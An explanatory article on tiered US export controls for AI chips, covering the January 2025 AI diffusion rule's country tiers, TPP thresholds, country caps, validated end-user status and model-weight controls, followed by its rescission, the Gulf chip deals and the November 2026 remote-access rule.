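# Tiered access to AI chips: the 2025 AI diffusion rule and the alternatives to outright denial

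## What graded access to AI computing power means

Graded access to AI computing power is an export policy in which a state that controls advanced AI chips decides, country by country, how many chips others may have, how good those chips may be, or what they may have instead. The alternative is outright denial, which divides countries into those that may buy advanced chips and those that may not. The main attempt to grade access worldwide was the US AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which set different terms for close allies, for arms-embargoed states and for everyone in between. The US government never enforced it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and it formally did so in November 2026. Graded access is still under discussion, and some proposals would extend it to China, for instance by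 renting Chinese companies computing power instead of selling them chips. Much of the argument is about whether a country that gets some access has less reason to race for advanced AI than a country that gets none.

### Why chips matter and why the United States can ration them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialised chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, bases its case for controlling chips on this requirement in the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 graphics processing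 units (GPUs) as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

Running a finished model, which the industry calls inference, also takes chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, researching stronger models and doing safety work, so more for one use leaves less for the others. A country with many chips can therefore train bigger models, answer more queries and let each model reason for longer. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds that if AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, the total stock of chips for inference could decide who keeps the lead.

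Chips are also the ingredient that a government can most easily withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with data and algorithms, which anyone can easily copy once they are published. A chip is a physical object that inspectors can count. It can do only a limited amount of work at once, and whoever holds it decides who uses it. The supply chain is narrow too. By the paper's figures, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

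Two of those three companies are not American. US law covers their products through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US licensing rules to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but only at parity with China in AI models, which suggests that the United States has more to withhold in chips than in models.

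In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips to China and put controls on the equipment for making them. A year later its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to several more groups of countries. For Macau and Country Group D:5 (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Russia), BIS applied a presumption of denial, so it refuses applications unless there is an exceptional reason. Other destinations got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

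*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the policy before 2025 as a simple line around China and a small handful of countries. That fairly summarizes who got chips, though the 2023 rule already had a middle group of countries that needed permission and could in theory expect to get it.

### Grading by country, performance and quantity

Sorting by country is the oldest method and the easiest to write down. Its weakness is diversion, in which controlled chips move from a permitted buyer to a prohibited one. BIS cited open-source reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries.

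Grading by performance requires a measure of how powerful a chip is. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. The formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and it is doubled because each step counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

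Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of computing power. Nvidia lists its speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data and that the regulation does not count. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives about 15,800 TPP. (The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.) The H100's total is more than three times 4,800 TPP, one of the licensing thresholds. Dividing any quantity of TPP by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents.

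Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the thresholds. The Institute for Progress gives its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which works out to 2,368 TPP, just below another threshold at 2,400. But TPP measures arithmetic speed, and inference usually depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Although the H20 is slow at arithmetic, it is highly competitive for its price on some inference work. A TPP limit therefore restricts training more than inference.

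A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. When the US government was deciding in late 2025 whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more. When chips are only one generation behind, limiting their performance but not their number raises the buyer's costs more than it limits the buyer's total computing power.

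The third method is to limit how many chips a buyer can get. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 chips would finish a run of that size in about 12 days, while 1,000 chips would need more than three years. Real clusters run well below peak speed, so both would take longer, but the ratio would stay the same. A buyer with 1,000 chips can run useful models and train small ones, but cannot realistically train a leading one.

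A country cap is a quantity limit on the total TPP that exporters may send to one country over a set period. The diffusion rule's standard cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,800 TPP each, that equals 50,000 H100s, the same figure as in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). Because the cap counts performance, not units, better chips use it up faster. Nvidia's later B300 has about 60,000 TPP at 4 bits, so the same cap would cover only about 13,000 of them.

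### Grading by form, and what the supplier can take back

Instead of a chip, a supplier can offer computing time on a chip, answers from a model, or the model itself. These options differ in what the recipient can do and, just as much, in whether the supplier can later withdraw access.

Someone who owns a chip can train or run any model on it, resell it or rent it out. The supplier can refuse further orders but has no practical control over chips it has already sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on checking how buyers use chips after the sale but provide no way to do so. Although the sale is permanent, the chips become less valuable for frontier work as they age. The Institute for Progress found that recent generations stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years.

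Remote access to chips means renting computing power on hardware in someone else's data centre. The customer can still train a model of its own design, but Sastry and colleagues explain that its instructions arrive over a network that the holder of the chips controls and, at the crudest, can unplug. Cutting off a customer stops only future work, because the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, reports the worry that a host government could seize an American-run data centre on its soil if it believed a major breakthrough was near, with Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a parallel. A seizure would leave the American operator with little power to cut off access.

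Model access, often called API access after the software interface it uses, gives the user less than other forms of access. The user sends questions or tasks over the internet and gets results, while the developer keeps the model's weights. The user can write software, analyse documents or build a commercial product this way, but cannot inspect the weights or use the developer's chips to train a rival system. This form of access is the easiest to withdraw because the developer can close an account at once, although whatever the user has built or learned by then remains. The diffusion rule put no new restrictions on model access.

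By contrast, someone who is given a model's weights can run it on their own chips without the developer, retrain it, and remove its safeguards. The developer then has no real hope of withdrawing access. BIS notes that anyone who steals weights can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says these open-weight models cannot be contained once released.

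Countries with enough chips to run open-weight models also have a fallback in any bargain over access. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. For these countries, an offer of model access is therefore worth only the difference between the best closed model and the best open one. It is worth much more to a country without enough chips.

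### Racing, and whose incentives are in question

Racing means spending more, or accepting more risk, to reach advanced AI before or alongside a competitor. Either is enough by itself. A government that spends heavily on domestic chip factories is racing even if its AI companies test their models with great care. So is a company that moves computing power from safety work to capability research without increasing its budget.

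How strong the incentive is depends on what kind of race people think they are in. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says US national security circles see a sprint, won by the first country to introduce artificial general intelligence. It argues that the race is better seen as a marathon in which countries compete to put AI to use. A delay of some months could decide the outcome of a sprint, and both sides have reason to take risks. Who trains a given model first matters much less in a marathon, and denying access to chips achieves less.

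Graded access affects the incentives of three parties, and a policy that reassures one may alarm another. The excluded rival, in practice China, has to decide whether partial access is a good enough substitute for chips of its own. The power to cut a customer off reassures the supplier, but it also gives the customer a reason to build something that nobody can cut off. A country with limited access, such as the United Arab Emirates or India, might settle for using AI without trying to lead in it, or it might look for another supplier. Winter-Levy notes that Saudi Arabia, while facing US chip restrictions, invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. The United States, as the supplier, could use a long lead to slow down for safety, though nothing obliges it to, and sharing chips shortens the lead.

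### The choice as it stood in December 2024

A month before the diffusion rule, Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics to sort the American debate into three strategies. He calls the groupings crude, and people mix them, for instance by supporting controls on chips but opposing them on software.

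A strategy of control would keep advanced chips, big clusters and the weights of frontier models within a small group of close allies, excluding India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. Its supporters tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years, and they fear theft from data centres abroad. They also argue that the contest between the United States and China already pushes both to cut corners, and that exporting the means to compete could turn it into a race among three or four countries, with less opportunity for anyone to test systems properly. The strategy relies on China being unable or unwilling to supply the excluded countries. That was plausible in 2024, but Winter-Levy does not expect it to last for ever.

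Supporters of diffusion want American technology sold abroad as widely and quickly as possible. They argue that denial creates competitors, citing US controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow, and Britain's attempt to hoard textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Early sellers of cloud services and software also tend to keep their customers. Their position assumes that AI will spread over decades, more like electricity than the atomic bomb. Both sides' arguments depend heavily on timing. Briefly delaying a competitor may be worth almost any commercial loss if a decisive breakthrough is two years off, but is close to worthless if it is twenty years off.

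The third strategy, leverage, treats access as something to trade, and it comes closest to graded access. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted buyers to accept security and safety conditions, such as protecting model weights from theft, reporting AI incidents and checking the identity of data-centre customers. Others would ask for wider concessions, such as dropping the Chinese supplier Huawei. The seller has to judge its bargaining power correctly, because asking for too much loses the customer to China and asking for too little gives away a strategic technology. Negotiation is also slow, and Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences for its partnership with the Emirati company G42. One industry source told Winter-Levy that country caps would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how far Washington trusts each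 state.

Winter-Levy focuses on what to do about third countries. He treats China as a thief, a competing supplier or a rival in the race, and hardly ever as a customer, so the racing argument of 2024 was mainly about keeping new entrants out. He judged that the Biden administration was leaning towards using chip access as leverage, with caps for individual countries still under discussion. BIS published the diffusion rule, which included those caps, in January 2025.

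## How the January 2025 AI diffusion rule worked

Before the diffusion rule, a company in Poland or Brazil needed no US licence to buy Nvidia H100s. Under the rule, exporters would need a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote exceptions and approval policies that depended on where the buyer had its headquarters, how many chips it wanted and how well it would guard them. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies that could move quickly were free to use the new exceptions from the start. The Commerce Department dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

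The licence requirement covered chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more, and chips rated at 1,600 TPP or more that also had a high performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined many small, dense chips into the equivalent of a large one. The H100 was far above the 4,800 TPP threshold, but the weaker H20 met neither test, so a buyer in Brazil could import any number of H20s without a licence. BIS also extended an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful gaming cards, to every country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5.

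### Three tiers of country

BIS wrote one new list of countries, referred to an existing one, and treated all other countries as a third group. It did not call these groups tiers; lawyers supplied the labels. For example, the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* numbers the groups from 1 to 3.

The rule created a new list for the top tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. According to BIS, a country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its partners. The list included only ten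 of the European Union's 27 members.

A company in the top tier could buy advanced chips in any quantity without a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier without permission, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Both the chips' destination and the parent company's headquarters had to be in the top tier, so the German subsidiary of a Brazilian company could not use the exception.

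The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, which Perkins Coie lists as 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them, and for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, wherever it operated. The one exception, which predated the rule, let exporters send China some weaker chips, and some chips not meant for data centres, if they notified BIS at least 25 days ahead and it raised no objection. BIS now asked for more information with each notice, including the chip's memory bandwidth and the size of any cluster it would join.

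China was denied advanced data-centre chips before the rule and under it. The new gradations in access applied only to third countries. BIS offered China no larger allowance in return for restraint, so the rule would not have tested whether partial access to chips makes a rival less inclined to race, even if BIS had enforced it.

The middle tier was all the remaining countries, roughly 150, including India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers there had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit.

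### Small orders

The quickest of these was a small order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips in a calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each.

The limit covered the buyer's combined total from all suppliers under this exception. It applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Suppliers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and the exception did not permit later transfers within the country. The supplier had to get a signed statement before shipping that the buyer was still under its limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days after the export. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS.

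BIS chose a limit that it described as well below what a company needs to train the most advanced models. Even at peak 16-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10^26 operations, roughly the number used in the largest training runs of 2025.

Small orders did not count towards the country cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. The rule also did not limit how many companies in one country could place small orders. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying its full allowance, could together import about 51,000 H100s in a year. That is slightly more than the country cap for three years, though the chips would be divided among the thirty companies.

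### The country cap

A middle-tier buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s in a year could apply for an ordinary export licence. BIS would presume approval until its licences for that country totalled 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, which was the cap for 2025 through 2027.

Once licences reached that total, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse further applications under a "policy of denial", which is firmer than the presumption of denial it applied to China.

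The allowance was a single total for 2025 through 2027, so a country that used all of it in 2025 had nothing left for the next two years. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward it, and neither did chips that had broken down, gone missing or left the country. BIS set the same default for every middle-tier country, so India and Malta each had an allowance of 50,000 H100s.

BIS included no method for dividing the cap among companies in the same country, so early applicants had the advantage. To discourage hoarding, BIS required each application to include a purchase order or similar contract, which could be conditional on BIS granting the licence. For the same reason, licences for these chips would generally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS also planned to publish a running total for each country so that buyers could see how much of the cap remained.

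A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by assuring the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests. BIS did not specify what the assurance had to contain, and its list of countries that had given one was empty when it published the rule. A company could start the process by requesting chips beyond the cap in its licence application and naming the officials in its government for Washington to contact.

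The rule was unclear in at least one case, when an American company without special status wanted chips for a data centre in a middle-tier country such as Brazil. Under one paragraph, companies headquartered in the top tier had a presumption of approval wherever they operated. The next paragraph applied the cap to any shipment to a middle-tier country. Both paragraphs covered this case, and BIS did not explain which would prevail.

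### Why a fixed cap buys less each year

As chips improved, the cap would cover fewer of them: 50,000 H100s, but only about 13,000 B300s.

Each B300 does more work than an H100, so this drop does not by itself mean less computing power. But there is some loss, because TPP is based on a chip's highest score across all bit lengths. Much of the gain in recent chips comes from very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them. A buyer who trains at 16 bits therefore uses up allowance on 4-bit speed it may never need.

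The greater loss comes from not growing while the leaders do, and BIS's figures allow a rough estimate of its size. BIS's schedule of allowances for approved data-centre companies rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) to 1.899 billion in early 2026 (about 120,000) and 5.064 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS explained that each figure represented a cluster about 12 months behind the one needed to train the most advanced models. The allowance for early 2026 should therefore roughly equal the leading cluster of early 2025, and the allowance for early 2027 should roughly equal the leading cluster of early 2026.

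On that reading, the cap for an entire country equaled about 42 percent of one leading cluster in early 2025 (50,000 out of 120,000) and about 16 percent a year later (50,000 out of 320,000). BIS fixed the cap through 2027 and promised annual reviews of the allowances for later years. A middle-tier government that expected AI to matter more each year could see in advance that its country's share of the world's computing power would shrink unless its companies qualified for better terms.

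### National validated end users

The alternative to the cap was to become a validated end user, a data-centre company that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had created this status for data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it into national and universal versions.

National status was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5. It covered one country at a time, so a company that wanted data centres in both Brazil and India needed two approvals, each with its own allowance under the schedule above. Dividing the schedule's TPP figures by 15,825, almost exactly the rating of an H100, gives round numbers, so BIS evidently planned in H100s and converted the results to TPP. The allowance began at 40,000 H100-equivalents, grew by 20,000 a quarter until it reached 120,000 in early 2026, and then by 50,000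 a quarter until it reached 320,000 at the start of 2027.

These limits applied to the total a company could have installed at one time, not to new purchases each quarter, and were separate from the country cap. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an imaginary company, ABC, has its licensed chips counted against its host country's allowance until it becomes a validated end user, after which it draws on its own allowance. Several validated companies could operate in the same country, each with the full amount. By 2027, one validated company could hold more than six times as many chips as the default cap allowed all of the country's other licensed buyers combined.

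As a result, the cap mainly limited computing power that Washington had not vetted, rather than a country's total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hoped the low default would encourage companies to seek validation. One passage of the rule makes a company's national status conditional on an arrangement between its government and the United States, and allows BIS to revoke the status if either side ends the arrangement. Another provides only that Washington may seek assurances before it approves a company. On either reading, a government's relations with Washington could decide whether its companies got past the cap.

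### Universal validated end users

Only companies headquartered in a top-tier country, or whose ultimate parent was, could get universal status. The large American cloud companies were the obvious candidates. A single approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but set no such target for national applications.

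The limits were shares of the company's total AI computing power, including that of its parents and subsidiaries:

- no more than 25 percent outside the top tier, so at least 75 percent had to stay in the United States and the 18 allies
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the top tier
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

A company with one million H100-equivalents could put 250,000 of them in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country. It had to build in at least four countries to use the full 25 percent. The limits were shares of the company's total, so they rose as it added chips, while the country cap stayed fixed. Chips sent to a universal validated end user did not count against that cap.

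The 7 percent limit kept any one middle-tier country from becoming a major centre for an American company's computing power. It also favoured very large providers, because a company needed about 714,000 H100-equivalents in total before its 7 percent share exceeded the 50,000 allowed under an ordinary country cap.

A company had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending any chips to a data centre at a new site. It had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another, and BIS could add conditions to the move or require a licence.

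### What validated companies had to promise

Both versions of the status carried many security conditions, mostly aimed at preventing diversion, theft of model weights or Chinese influence. A company could have no ties to the military and intelligence bodies covered by US export rules. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, in practice mainly Huawei. It also had to report joint ventures with companies from those places and any investments by them, except very small ones. BIS could inspect its records and facilities, and the company had to account for its chips at each site twice a year.

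The physical and digital standards were close to those for sensitive US government data. Data centres had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for commercial cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Rooms holding the core servers could have no windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. Each company also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of its chips, a danger that critics of building overseas had illustrated with the Suez Canal. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the main rules on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

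Some conditions protected the weights of frontier models. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through any interface that reached them. If someone could extract the weights within six months at an interface's normal rate, the company had to allow access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

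National validated end users also had to give BIS lists of their customers and explain how they could prove that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a short enough delay shows that a chip is close to the server.

The rule limited how many chips companies could buy, but its most important restriction was on what they could do with them. Without permission, a validated end user could not train a closed model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations at any site outside the top tier, or rent out computing power for that purpose to a company from outside the top tier. An Indian company, which fell in the middle tier, could therefore have 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027 and still need US permission to train a closed frontier model on them. It could run models for its customers, train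 smaller ones, and fine-tune a frontier model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

### An example: 20,000 H100s for a Brazilian company

Suppose a Brazilian cloud company wants 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 316 million TPP. These were its options:

| Route | Limit in H100-equivalents | Counts against Brazil's cap? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
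| Small orders | About 1,700 a year | No | The full order would take almost 12 years |
| Ordinary licence | 50,000 for all of Brazil, 2025–2027 | Yes | Other buyers may use the cap first |
| Licence after the cap is doubled | 100,000 for all of Brazil, 2025–2027 | Yes | Brazil's government must give assurances |
| National validated end user | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 | No | Security conditions and a government arrangement |
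| Renting from a universal validated end user | 7 percent of the provider's chips | No | The provider owns the chips |

An ordinary licence would probably be the simplest choice if the company applied early. The order would use 40 percent of Brazil's cap, leaving 30,000 H100-equivalents for all other licensed buyers in the country until the end of 2027. That would not be enough for two more orders of the same size. The company could slightly reduce its use of the cap by getting 1,700 chips a year through small orders.

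National validation would free the company from competing for Brazil's cap, but its order was only half the allowance available on the first day. To qualify, it would have to rebuild its data centres to American standards, remove Chinese equipment and disclose its customers. Those changes are easier to justify for a company that expects to need 100,000 chips later than for one that will stop at 20,000. Brazil's government had reason to help the company get validated, because the whole cap would then remain for others.

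The company could not get universal validation because it was headquartered in Brazil. It could rent from an American provider with that status, but the provider would need about 286,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to place 20,000 in Brazil. The company could also rent chips in the United States. Those chips would not count against any Brazilian allowance, but the company's data and access would then depend on a provider under American law.

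The company's choice could also depend on how it planned to use the chips. At peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 59 days, so the order was large enough to train a model above the threshold. The rule expressly barred companies with validated status from training such a model without BIS's permission. It placed no such ban on buyers with ordinary licences, although BIS could attach conditions to a licence.

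### The control on model weights

Limits on chips would achieve little if a company could acquire a finished frontier model. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations to its control list. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence, with a presumption of denial for companies from outside the top tier.

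BIS chose the number of training operations because it considered this a reasonable stand-in for a model's abilities, and it said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It showed how to count operations with a simple network of N weights. For each piece of training data, the network makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

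total operations = 6 × N × D

Developers use the same formula to estimate the size of training runs for language models, whose data is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). A model that uses one trillion weights on every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

Developers also had to count some of the operations used to train and run other models. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Without this provision, a company could have stayed below the threshold by training a small model largely on a frontier model's answers.

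The control also covered foreign developers. BIS applied a new foreign direct product rule to model weights, so a French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in France would need a US licence to send the weights to a customer in India.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that their benefits for researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. Models built on published weights were generally exempt too, unless the additional training used at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That figure comes from the control list, while the explanatory text at the front of the rule gives 2 × 10^25.

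Under the exemption for open models, an American developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one company in India could publish them for everyone, including people in China, without a licence. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model using published methods. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if an equally good one was free to download. As open models improved, older closed models would drop out of the control, which would then cover only closed models more advanced than the best open ones.

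The rule did not stop people in other countries from using frontier models through an API, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and so are not exported. Its conditions for validated end users expressly allowed them to offer API access and rent out chips for running models. BIS said it would prohibit those services only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computing resources at home.

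A company headquartered in a top-tier country could send frontier model weights without a licence to its own facility in a middle-tier country, provided the site met the rules on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. An American developer could therefore serve customers in São Paulo from a data centre in Brazil. Those customers could build products on the best American model available but could not have a copy of its weights.

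## How the rule was withdrawn and what replaced it

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it was dropping the diffusion rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission by regulation and to issue a replacement later.

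All of these objections concerned American sellers and friendly buyers. The administration did not object to the rule's bottom tier, and on the same day BIS issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips and warned companies about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

Five days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had set out four options for the administration: keep the tiers and fix their faults, hoard chips in an American monopoly, repeal the rule without replacing it, or trade chips for concessions one country at a time. The administration started with repeal, negotiated with individual countries in the Gulf, and by November 2026 had returned to a smaller version of the tiers.

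### Eighteen months on the books

The diffusion rule stayed in force on paper after its withdrawal was announced, because removing it required another published rule. BIS did not publish that rule until 19 November 2026, and in the meantime exporters had to work out for themselves which parts still applied.

Exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to supply chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. This left it unclear whether a dealer still needed a licence to sell those chips to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

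The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took more than a year to answer. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, but said that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had until further notice.

For everyone else, the 2023 rules applied again. Buyers in Poland, India and Brazil needed no licence, while buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia did. BIS continued to refuse most sales to China, although in January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) opened case-by-case review for some chips of the H200's class. BIS never applied a country cap to anyone, so there is a record of what governments said when they expected one, but not of how they behave under one.

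### Deals with the Gulf

Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed licences, so Washington could bargain with both countries, and it began within days. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it would host, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

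The first large approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state's investment fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

These numbers were still large by the standard of the abandoned rule. If each GB300 counts as one B300, at about 60,000 TPP, 35,000 of them come to 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the diffusion rule's cap for all of Saudi Arabia through 2027, even if that cap had been doubled. Part of the total, however, reflects 4-bit speed, which matters less for training. Under the rule, a single company could have received that much computing power only as a validated end user, and not until 2026.

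The Carnegie article had urged Washington to bargain hard with the Gulf states, in particular by making them stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. The conditions Commerce announced for the two companies covered security and reporting. The article also warned that dozens of bilateral negotiations as slow as the one over Microsoft and G42 would overwhelm the departments responsible. Deals with two countries in six months are too few to test that warning. Both countries also had more money to invest in the United States than most of the former middle tier.

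### A programme to sell more, and a draft to license everyone

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, makes American products easier to buy where the law already permits the sale. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and finance. The packages still have to comply with export controls, so the programme gives a country no chip allowance or licence exemption. It belongs with what Winter-Levy called diffusion.

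In March 2026, Reuters reported on a much more restrictive draft rule. Exporters would again have needed permission to sell AI chips almost anywhere, with stricter requirements for larger installations. For installations of 200,000 chips or more, foreign governments might have had to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. This would in effect have made the Emirati deal the general rule, even for allies. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from interagency review about a week after the report.

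Carnegie had pointed out in 2025 that a government could impose the same blanket licence requirement whether it wanted to keep all the chips or sell them at a high price. The difference lies in how it treats licence applications, so a buyer could not tell from the rule which was intended. Carnegie expected allies to respond to severe limits by slowing their cooperation on controls against China.

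Work continued on a narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it as a cut-down diffusion rule that industry might see as soon as September. It came out in mid-November, when the Commerce Department was already under pressure over Megaspeed, a company whose deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China. Commerce issued the rule without first asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

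### What the November 2026 rule removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, meaning it applies while the public comments on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

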